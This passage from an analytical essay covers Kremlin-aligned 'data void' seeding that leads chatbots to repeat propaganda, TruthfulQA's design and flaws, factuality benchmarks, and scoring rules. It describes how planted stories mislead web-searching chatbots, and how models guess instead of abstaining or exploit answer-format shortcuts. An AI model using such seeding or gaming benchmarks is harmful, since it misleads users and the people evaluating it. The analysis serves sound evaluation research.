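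Almost all of those 34 answers came from prompts about obscure details that closely matched the network's own stories. Prompts about well-known false claims, which major news outlets had debunked, produced almost no links. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful seeding would have affected all kinds of prompts. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for choosing obscure ones.

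Alyukov and colleagues' argument is weak where it assumes that seeding would work equally well on every topic. False documents have the most effect when little true text competes with them, so a successful campaign would also show up mainly on obscure questions. A propagandist can create the gap by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had reason to cover. An article in Lawfare describes how such a story spreads through fringe sites until chatbots that summarise the web pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create data voids on purpose.

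Later audits support the claim that scarce coverage makes chatbots vulnerable. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. The models found these claims through live search, so the result does not show that they had learned the claims in training.

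People can exploit the same weakness by planting false stories. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study in which Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, and 52% directly refuted them. Demos warns that propagandists place false stories on respectable-looking sites so that chatbots with web search will rely on them.

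The choice of questions explains much of the difference between these figures. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested 300 queries about the war in Ukraine. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network. The study counted citations, and an answer can cite a source to dispute it.

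Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits exaggerated how often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda because they relied on too few questions and models. Their larger, automated audit found that leading chatbots were much less likely to do so than previous work had suggested, especially in answers to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. These results are consistent with the high rates in GDI's test, because GDI deliberately chose topics with little coverage.

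Seeding can explain why a false page exists, and scarcity can explain why a chatbot relies on it, but neither shows whether the page reached the model through its training corpus. Alyukov and colleagues note in an appendix that the chatbots they tested could all start web searches without being told to. Maristany de las Casas thinks the available data can't show whether large-scale seeding is happening.

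A better test of whether the false answers come from training would turn off web search and ask the model about false claims that the network published before the model's training cutoff, and about similar claims from after it. If the model endorsed the earlier claims more often, the training corpus would be a likely source. A developer could go further and train two small models, one with the network's pages and one without.

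## TruthfulQA, the test built on common human falsehoods

The choice of questions matters as much for TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Joshi and colleagues used in their persona experiments, as it does for audits of propaganda. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. (Nothing in particular does.)

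The researchers aimed the test at the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They tried their first questions on it and discarded those that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without trying them on GPT-3 first.

### Truth, information and "no comment"

An answer in TruthfulQA counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" is false by this standard, even though it is true according to astrology. A myth counts as false however often it appears in the training text. This is why Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA as a test of factuality rather than hallucination.

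An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answered "I have no comment" to every question would score 100% for truth. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately. They graded the answers themselves without seeing which model had written each one, choosing from a list of labels with fixed scores between 0 and 1. Answering "You smash a mirror" to a question about what happens if you smash a mirror scores 1 for truth and 0 for information. For a question about what share of their brains people use, an answer that expresses uncertainty but suggests around 10% scores 0.2 for truth and 0.7 for information. Answers with a truth score of at least 0.5 count as true.

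For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. Of these answers, 94% were true, and 87% were both true and informative.

### The results from 2021

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions. With the default prompt, the largest GPT-3 managed only 20%, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 percentage points less truthful than the smallest model in its family, which Lin and colleagues describe as 60 times smaller. (The parameter counts make it 48 times smaller.)

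The table gives the results for two families. The last column is the number of true and informative answers divided by the number of informative ones.

| Model | Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
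| GPT-3 | 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo | 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-J | 6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, careful prompt | 175B | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |

The smallest models scored highest on truthfulness because more of their answers contained no information. A third of GPT-Neo's answers were true but uninformative, compared with about 9% of GPT-J's. With the default prompt, about one in five informative answers was true, whatever the model's size. The larger models gave more false answers mainly because they gave more informative ones.

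That cannot be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasion helps much less. A model's score in this version is the total probability it gives to the listed true answers, divided by the total it gives to all listed answers. GPT-J scored 12 points lower than the smallest model in its family, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

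### Better prediction and more myths

Lin and colleagues had expected larger models to do worse. They distinguish two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that it has not learned something well enough from its corpus, such as multiplication. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. A larger model should make fewer such mistakes. The second is that it repeats a false claim found in human text, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. These imitative falsehoods should become more common as models get better at predicting human text.

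The questions' odd wording could also have caused the false answers. To test this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. For example, GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but that mops can be used to clean floors. On these matched control questions, larger models in every family were more truthful. Rewording the original questions made little difference. GPT-3 still answered that goldfish have a three-second memory, however the researchers worded the question.

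The controls are good evidence that grammar was not the problem, but weaker evidence that the models generally tended to assert myths. Replacing "broomsticks" with "mops" also removes a hint about the kind of text the question comes from. A passage about the uses of broomsticks may well come from a story about witches, in which "flying" is the right continuation. Other questions contain stronger hints, such as the request for a fact that the government is lying about.

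The researchers also did not count how often the false answers appeared in any training corpus, and some of those answers do not look like popular myths. GPT-J put the share of the brain people typically use at about 20%, not the mythical 10%. It named Norway, Russia and Saudi Arabia when asked for EU countries with big oil reserves, though none of them is in the EU. Lin and colleagues accept that some questions probably exploit other weaknesses, but they believe imitative falsehoods make up a substantial part of the errors.

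Selecting questions that GPT-3 failed also put that model at a disadvantage. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 had an average truth score of 0.28, compared with 0.21 on the whole test. It trailed the smallest GPT-3 by 0.09 instead of 0.12, and the second-largest version now had the lowest score. The selection therefore exaggerated the trend of larger models scoring lower, but did not create it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, notes that the trend also appeared in model families that played no part in the filtering.

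### Answers from Professor Smith

A model's default answer may not be the best one it can give. The default prompt in TruthfulQA consists of six ordinary trivia questions with answers. Its careful prompt introduces a Professor Smith, who must interpret questions literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With the careful prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers 58% of the time, up from 20%, but most of the gain came from declining to answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

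Even so, GPT-3 did not decline to answer at random. If it had randomly withheld enough answers to match the drop in informative ones, its true and informative answers would have fallen to about 12%. The model could evidently distinguish, at least partly, between its better and worse answers, an ability the default prompt did not bring out. A prompt in the style of a conspiracy theorist had the opposite effect, reducing true answers to 12.5%. The persona hypothesis would explain both changes.

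The prompt could even reverse the effect of size. In a February 2022 update, Evans, Lin and Hilton included results from Anthropic, which had trained its models to behave as if they always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among the largest of these models, bigger ones did better on the multiple-choice questions. With neither that training nor the prompt, Anthropic's models showed the same decline with size as GPT-3. Given this reversal, it seems more likely that larger models are better at continuing whatever kind of text the prompt resembles than that they are simply more prone to repeating the myths in their training text.

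### Scaling and post-training after 2021

The 2022 update also covered two other new systems in which scores rose with size among the largest models. Gopher, which had up to 280 billion parameters and no special training in truthfulness, improved slightly on GPT-3. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained with human ratings, improved much more. But each trend rested on only three model sizes. Extending InstructGPT's trend in a straight line gave a model with 10²⁰ parameters a score of 48%, about half the human level, although the researchers expected faster progress.

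Post-training also made the answers harder to grade. InstructGPT often replied that it was "difficult to say definitively" whether something was true, sometimes giving a bogus reason. The software that Lin and colleagues had trained to imitate human graders overestimated InstructGPT's truthfulness, probably because answers with caveats were usually true in its training examples.

Some other tasks on which larger models had done worse soon showed similar reversals. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) retested 11 such tasks, not including TruthfulQA, with models of up to 540 billion parameters. On six of them, performance fell as models grew to a certain size, then rose in larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) still listed TruthfulQA as a case of "unwanted imitation", based on the 2021 results.

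*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the trend has gone and that larger models now seem to do better even without post-training. Models with post-training score substantially higher than base models that match them on general tests. The post attributes this to a "truthful orientation", which a model needs in addition to background knowledge. The reversal in base models has several possible causes, including size, cleaner corpora and more pages that debunk the myths in question, and the scores alone cannot separate them.

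*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025), published the following month, tested 12 open models in five languages. An automatic grader rated 75.9% of the English answers from the post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as truthful, compared with 66.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Human graders, who checked a sample of 100 questions, gave both versions 67% but gave the 70-billion-parameter base model only 36%. The advantage of size is therefore less certain than that of post-training.

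In Spanish, the same base model scored 58%, apparently because it gave more evasive answers. Only 67% of its Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98% in English. Answers like "no comment" can therefore still distort comparisons.

The choice of post-training data also affects the score. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), one model with 8 billion parameters scored from about 47 to 61, depending on which set of preferred and rejected answers it learned from.

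### Leaked questions and disputed answers

Some of the improvement may come from models having been trained on the test questions. Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered training data. For example, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) records that UltraFeedback, a widely used post-training set of 63,967 prompts with rated answers, took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports checks for overlap with only a few other test sets and advises users to remove any benchmark questions themselves. By contrast, *SmolTulu* (2024) found a contamination rate of 0.61% for TruthfulQA in a later set of preference data.

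The answer key also has faults. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7. They then revised 43 questions, but estimated that readers would still dispute 2% to 6% of their judgements.

After checking Llama 3.1 405B's answers, Bang and colleagues were more critical of TruthfulQA. Some studies contradict the answer key's claim that there is no strong evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development. The key also lists recreational cannabis as illegal in every Asian country, which was untrue for a time after Thailand decriminalised it. Asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki" and lost the mark, because the key's answer is that the letters do not stand for anything.

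Bang and colleagues found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, on which the standard multiple-choice scoring marked Llama wrong although it could have been right. The score depends on which listed answer the model gives the highest probability, and that may be a false option because its tone is closer to the model's own, so the answer key doesn't necessarily contain 200 errors. When Llama could answer freely, it often gave a more careful reply than any on the list.

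In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions whose answers change over time. By July 2025, 36.88% of TruthfulQA's reference answers to these questions no longer matched what the researchers found online. Their percentages are consistent with 59 outdated answers among 160 time-sensitive questions, and those 59 make up about 7% of the whole test. The true number could differ, since their automatic search was right only about 90% of the time. On 23% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that the old key marked wrong, so newer training text can lower a model's score.

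### Passing without the question

Lin and colleagues scored each multiple-choice answer separately, but other testers began to show models all the options at once. This lets a model guess from the options alone. If three of four options are versions of the rumour that Walt Disney's body is frozen, the fourth is probably correct. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner showed that such simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

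The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They found that models' scores on the two versions were closely related and nearly all models did better on the new one, so the extra options in the original had probably not helped them much.

The new version has its own weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it then picked the true answer in 83% of the other half. Not all of this accuracy comes from exploiting patterns unrelated to truth. Many answers restate the question, so a model that has learned why chameleons change colour can choose between "to regulate their temperature" and "to blend into any background" without seeing the question.

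A stricter audit, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), excludes such knowledge by using a simple classifier that sees only six features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. The classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the audit's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference is natural because the right reply to a myth is often "no", but it means a model could raise its score by disagreeing more often.

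Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs most open to these shortcuts, leaving 476 of 790. The classifier then did little better than chance, but the ranking of 14 open models barely changed. The shortcuts therefore make a given score hard to interpret, but they do not seem to explain which models scored higher.

### Recent scores

The latest scores are far above those of 2021. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) reports 81.57 for a 35-billion-parameter model, which it describes as the highest score in its comparison. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)*, a public list of results from May 2026, puts that model just behind Qwen3-235B, which scored 81.88. None of the 17 models on another public list, LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA*, scores above 77.5%.

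These numbers can't be compared directly with each other or with the 58% from 2021, because "a TruthfulQA score" can refer to several different tests. *TriEval* (2026) used only the first 60 questions and asked for a single letter as the answer. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used another scoring method, which gave DeepSeek-V3 an accuracy of 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably already close to human level on the two-answer version in January 2025. Small differences near the top mean little because the answer key is disputed.

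A high score now shows that a model can usually recognise or repeat the accepted correction of a famous misconception. It does not show how the model would treat a less familiar falsehood that few pages correct, and Lin and colleagues warned from the start that a high score would not guarantee truthful answers in specialised fields. A low score is more informative because the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a model that still repeats the myths has probably had access to both the facts and the test.

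## What truthfulness benchmarks use as the correct answer

TruthfulQA uses answers its researchers wrote, and readers still dispute some of them. Most newer benchmarks take their answer keys, the lists of answers that count as correct, from published text. Much of that text is also in the tested models' training corpora. A high score therefore means a model agrees with sources the testers trust. Agreeing with them is usually close to being right, but the key and the corpus can contain the same mistakes.

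### Where the answers come from

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each question has at least two reference web pages, supplied by different people. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, reports that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, since SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded. They also removed 809 questions because the publishers of the reference pages restrict AI developers' use of their sites. This was meant to respect the publishers' wishes, but it also brings the answer key closer to the training corpora, because the remaining answers come from sites without such restrictions. Encyclopedias are the most common sources.

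Some benchmarks require their answers to come from the kind of text that models train on. In the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) that tests memory, Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer, so that models have probably had a chance to learn it. HalluLens also assumes that models have had a chance to learn what is in Wikipedia. For its short questions, software picks 5,000 Wikipedia pages, from obscure to well known, and writes a new question about each one whenever someone runs the test. Developers therefore can't train on the questions in advance, although they do train on the pages.

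Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, wanted an answer key that did not depend on training data. *AA-Omniscience* describes their benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program writes the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. But a model without web search can answer such a question only if it learned the fact in training, and many of these publications are probably in its training text. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the benchmark, released in November 2025, were about facts that first became public that year.

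### Long answers and invented names

A long answer can contain dozens of claims to check instead of one. HalluLens tests long answers separately with LongWiki, a set of 250 prompts such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. Software splits each response into claims and finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each. A language model then judges whether the passages support the claim.

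The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that have support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, which stops a model from scoring well by writing one safe sentence. If 24 of a response's 30 claims have support, precision is 80%, recall is 75% and F1 is 77.4%. Bang and colleagues leave out web search because it could turn up facts newer than the model's corpus. But a true claim missing from Wikipedia then lowers the score as much as an invented one.

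HalluLens's third test asks about things that do not exist, so it needs no answer key. Software swaps parts of the names of real species and medicines, or has language models make up businesses, events and products, and then checks that nothing real has the resulting name. GPT-4o treated 42.3% of these inventions as real, compared with 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B. However, Llama also declined to answer 56.8% of the short questions about Wikipedia pages, while GPT-4o declined 4.1%. Llama's better result on invented names may therefore come partly from a general tendency to decline questions.

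| Test | Source of the answer key | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Web pages, mainly encyclopedias | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 score of 55.6 | September 2025 |
| HalluLens, short questions | Wikipedia | GPT-4o, 52.6% correct | April 2025 |
| HalluLens, long answers | Wikipedia | GPT-4o, F1 score of 75.8 | April 2025 |
| HalluLens, invented names | None needed | Llama 3.1 405B, 6.9% accepted as real | April 2025 |
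| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Authoritative publications | Claude Fable 5.2, net score of 67 | Late 2026 |

The results are on different scales, and only the last one is for a current model. The HalluLens results are for models from 2024.

### Errors in the keys

Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 of the SimpleQA questions for conflicts between sources, using the original references and models with web search. They dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources gave different answers, and corrected some others. Some of the dropped questions may have had a defensible answer in the key, so the 12% is not an error rate. For numerical questions, they replaced single values with ranges. For example, the key now accepts any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 for Lilongwe, Malawi.

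These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model had not changed. The researchers then removed 73 questions that all the leading models got right, to leave more room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. Editing the test moved the score by about as much as a new version of a model might.

Other audits have found more serious problems. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, contain an error, such as a wrong answer or an unclear question. In the virology section, the figure was 57%. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote for advanced models. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research directly contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. Wrong answers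 are especially likely on hard questions because few people can check them. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its overall index of model ability with a refined set of 1,000 questions. It also revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience.

An answer key copied accurately from Wikipedia can still be wrong, because Wikipedia contradicts itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. If these facts come in pairs, at least half of them, or about 1.7% of all the facts, are false. If one article dates a bridge to 1887 and another dates it to 1889, a benchmark that drew its question from the first article would mark a model wrong for giving the date it learned from the second, even if that date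 was right.

Writing the questions and grading the responses adds more errors. When Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the answers their software had generated from Wikipedia, 97.2% were correct. The language model that graded the responses judged their correctness accurately 95.6% of the time.

### A key in which 5% of the answers are wrong

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers every question truthfully scores 95%, and any model that scores higher must have repeated some of the key's errors.

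If *a* is a model's accuracy on the 950 questions with a correct key, and *m* is the share of the 50 wrong answers that it repeats, then:

score = 0.95*a* + 0.05*m*

Model A gives true answers to 98% of the 950 questions where the key is right and to all 50 where it is wrong. Model B gives true answers to 96% of the 950 but repeats the key's error on 30 of the 50, perhaps because its training text included the pages used to write the key.

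| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 950 sound questions | 931 | 912 |
| Matches the wrong key on the other 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Score | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| Answers that are actually true | 98.1% | 93.2% at most |

Model B ranks higher, although it gave at least 49 more false answers. In general, matching the wrong answers in the key can add up to 5 points to a score, so a lead of less than 5 points does not prove that a model is more accurate even on the 950 sound questions. Only a lead of more than 10 points proves that it gave more true answers overall, because wherever the key is wrong, one model can get credit for a false answer while the other gets none for a true one.

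These are worst cases. If the errors in the key are random, such as typing mistakes, neither model is likely to repeat them, so both lose about 5% of their marks and their ranking mostly stays the same. The ranking is most at risk when the errors also appear in the training text, which is more likely when the key comes from popular web pages. The risk also grows as models improve. If one model is right on 40% of the questions and another on 70%, a few bad questions do not matter. Once both score above 90%, the error rate in the key can be larger than the difference between their scores.

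### When guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Even guessing a stranger's birthday scores better than abstaining, by an average of 1/365 of a point.

OpenAI looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. Adding a few hallucination tests would not change this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

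The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering is worth, on average:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above a threshold *t* can therefore set the penalty to *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
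|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(OpenAI's paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong, which raises its score from 60 to about 70 under ordinary scoring. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing lowers its score from 60 to about 40. Guessing and abstaining score equally well on average when the penalty is one-third of a point.

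OpenAI proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it, and a tester's choice of penalty could determine which model scores highest. If the threshold is explicit, one model can score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Testers could then check whether the model answers less often as the threshold rises.

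SimpleQA Verified's scoring only weakly discourages guessing. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model got right and the share of its attempts that were right. With *c* correct answers from *A* attempts at *N* questions, the score is 2*c*/(*N* + *A*). One more guess with probability *p* of being right adds, on average, 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score on average whenever *p* is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6%, so a guess with a 28% chance of being right would raise its score on average.

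Errors in the answer key lower a truthful model's score more when the penalty for wrong answers is heavier. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question truthfully scores 95 − 5*k* out of 100, where *k* is the penalty for each answer marked wrong. That is 80 with a penalty of 3 and 50 with a penalty of 9. With a penalty above 19, the model would score higher by answering nothing. A benchmark for very cautious answering therefore needs a key with very few errors.

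### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience scores a model by the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so a model that always abstains scores zero. Models are told to answer only if they are confident. In November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 in late 2026. The new version left out questions that most models could already answer, so the test had not become easier.

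The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model declined, answered only partly or answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 is a useful comparison because its accuracy and net score are both public. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12 of the 21% of questions it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Fable has the best net score, but when it doesn't know an answer, it guesses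 nearly as often as Astra. It makes fewer guesses overall because it knows more of the answers. Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable's, so it must have answered at least 12% of all the questions wrongly. Argon cannot have been wrong on more than 4% of them.

Which model is better depends on how bad a false answer is. With a penalty of 9 instead of 1 for each false answer, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, which is worse than not answering. This is a little unfair to Fable, which might abstain more often if the instructions mentioned the penalty. A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

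A developer may be able to reduce guessing without losing correct answers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show what caused the improvement. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its overall index, where accuracy has 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination has 5%. This partly does what OpenAI asked for, though accuracy still has twice the weight.

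Hallucination rates from different benchmarks can't be compared without checking how each one defines the rate. HalluLens divides the number of wrong answers by the number of attempts. By that definition, the rate on its short questions was 45% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 405B. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the same results give about 91% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama.

### Scoring answers when the sources disagree

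An answer key with one answer per question can't show whether a model detected that its sources disagree. Such disagreement is common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a quarter of ordinary factual questions brought up contradictory web pages.

Their measure, also called ConflictScore, applies to a response and a set of documents, such as the pages that a chatbot found through search. It has three steps:

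1. A language model splits the response into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant.
3. The software calculates two scores. One is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The other is the average, over all claims, of the number of contradicting documents divided by the number of supporting and contradicting documents together.

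Older measures such as FActScore treat all the documents as a single source. A claim can therefore pass if just one page supports it, which amounts to an "any support" policy.

A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, so that responses can do well by acknowledging both sides. In the researchers' example, two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two describe exceptions. A response that recommends vaccination for everyone conflicts with the last two, but all four support a response that recommends vaccination and mentions exceptions for severe allergies and pregnancy.

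The labelling works well on conflicts that are already known. On 2,293 test items, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 93.5% of the time about whether the documents conflicted over a claim. The researchers examined 50 of its apparent errors and traced 28 to faulty or outdated labels in the test data. If the sample is typical, the true accuracy was about 97%. However, such an audit checks only items where the model disagreed with the label, so it would miss any wrong labels that the model agreed with.

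The scores are harder to interpret for long responses. When Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports from conflicting pages, about half of the claims conflicted with at least one page. Instructions to hedge barely helped, and the most detailed instructions raised the figure for Qwen3-32B from 54% to 56%. One possible reason is that these instructions encourage sentences such as "A reports X, but B reports Y". The software may split each one into two claims and count both as one-sided, even though the report as a whole is balanced.

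Warning a model about conflicting evidence can also make its answers more truthful. The researchers gave four models web pages along with the two-option version of TruthfulQA, then showed them the ConflictScore results for their first answers and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by 1 to 2.4 points for the other three. Telling the models to weigh the evidence, without the ConflictScore results, gave smaller gains. The warning also made some answers worse. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model switched from the right answer, that only importing and selling it are illegal, to the wrong one, because several authoritative-looking pages supported it.

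### Three scores for the question about the brain

ConflictScore can't replace a test of truth because it gives every document the same weight. In the hypothetical corpus on how much of their brains people use, 60 documents repeat the 10% myth and 40 correct it. Forty of the 100 documents contradict the claim "People use only 10% of their brains", so its ratio is 0.40. Sixty contradict "People use nearly all of their brains", so the true claim gets a worse score of 0.60. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they also had a model rate the trustworthiness of the pages in the TruthfulQA experiment, accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

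The response "Some sources give 10% and others give nearly all of it" would get a perfect score of zero, since each document supports part of it. It describes the corpus accurately, but the user can't learn from it which figure is right.

A tester can learn more by separately recording whether the answer is true, whether any document in the corpus supports it, and whether it acknowledges the disagreement.

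| Answer | True? | Supported? | Conflict acknowledged? | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10%." | No | Yes | No | The model has repeated a popular error. |
| "10%, though some doctors disagree." | No | Yes | Yes | The model has learned both sides and favours the wrong one. |
| "About half." | No | No | No | The model has blended the two claims or made up a figure. |
| "About half, but estimates vary." | No | No | Yes | The model has noticed a dispute but has not learned either side of it accurately. |
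| "Nearly all of it." | Yes | Yes | No | The model favours the right side, and may or may not know the myth. |
| "Nearly all of it. The 10% figure is a myth." | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model has learned both sides and favours the right one. |

These errors call for different remedies. Removing copies of the myth or adding corrections would help a model that gives only the myth more than one that already mentions the correction as a minority view. It would make more sense to train the second model to give medical journals more weight. A model that answers "about half" needs better recall or more willingness to abstain. One answer is weak evidence for any of these diagnoses, so a tester should ask the question several times in different words.

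On other questions, a model can also guess luckily or infer correctly, and so give a true answer that no document supports.

Over a whole benchmark, the separate scores can also distinguish models that have the same truth score. Suppose two models each score 70%, with 70 true answers and 30 false ones. For the first model, 25 of the false answers have support in the corpus, so most of its errors probably come from the text. For the second, only 5 have support, so cleaning the text would do little.

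Adding the three scores together would be a mistake, because acknowledging a disagreement doesn't always make an answer better. An answer about minimum wages that leaves out the dispute among economists is overconfident, but an answer about the shape of the Earth doesn't need to mention people who think it is flat. Deciding whether to mention a disagreement requires judging the evidence, and counting the documents on each side isn't enough to do that.

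### Secret corpora and missing keys

Most developers keep their corpora secret, so testers often cannot tell whether the training text supports an answer. They can sometimes show that it does, because an answer found in a Wikipedia article older than the model was probably in the corpus. Showing that an answer has no support is much harder, since the corpus may include books, licensed archives or deleted web pages that testers cannot search. Testers can avoid this difficulty by asking about invented names or by testing models with public corpora.

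Without a reliable answer key, a tester can still check whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, the tester knows that at least two are wrong without knowing the real date. OpenAI's paper mentions several such methods of detecting hallucinations. They are good at finding guesses but bad at finding myths, since a model that has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains may repeat it every time.

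Another option is to test models in artificial worlds where the tester knows every fact, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Such a test can measure how well a model handles conflicting sources, but not whether its answers about medicine or history are correct.

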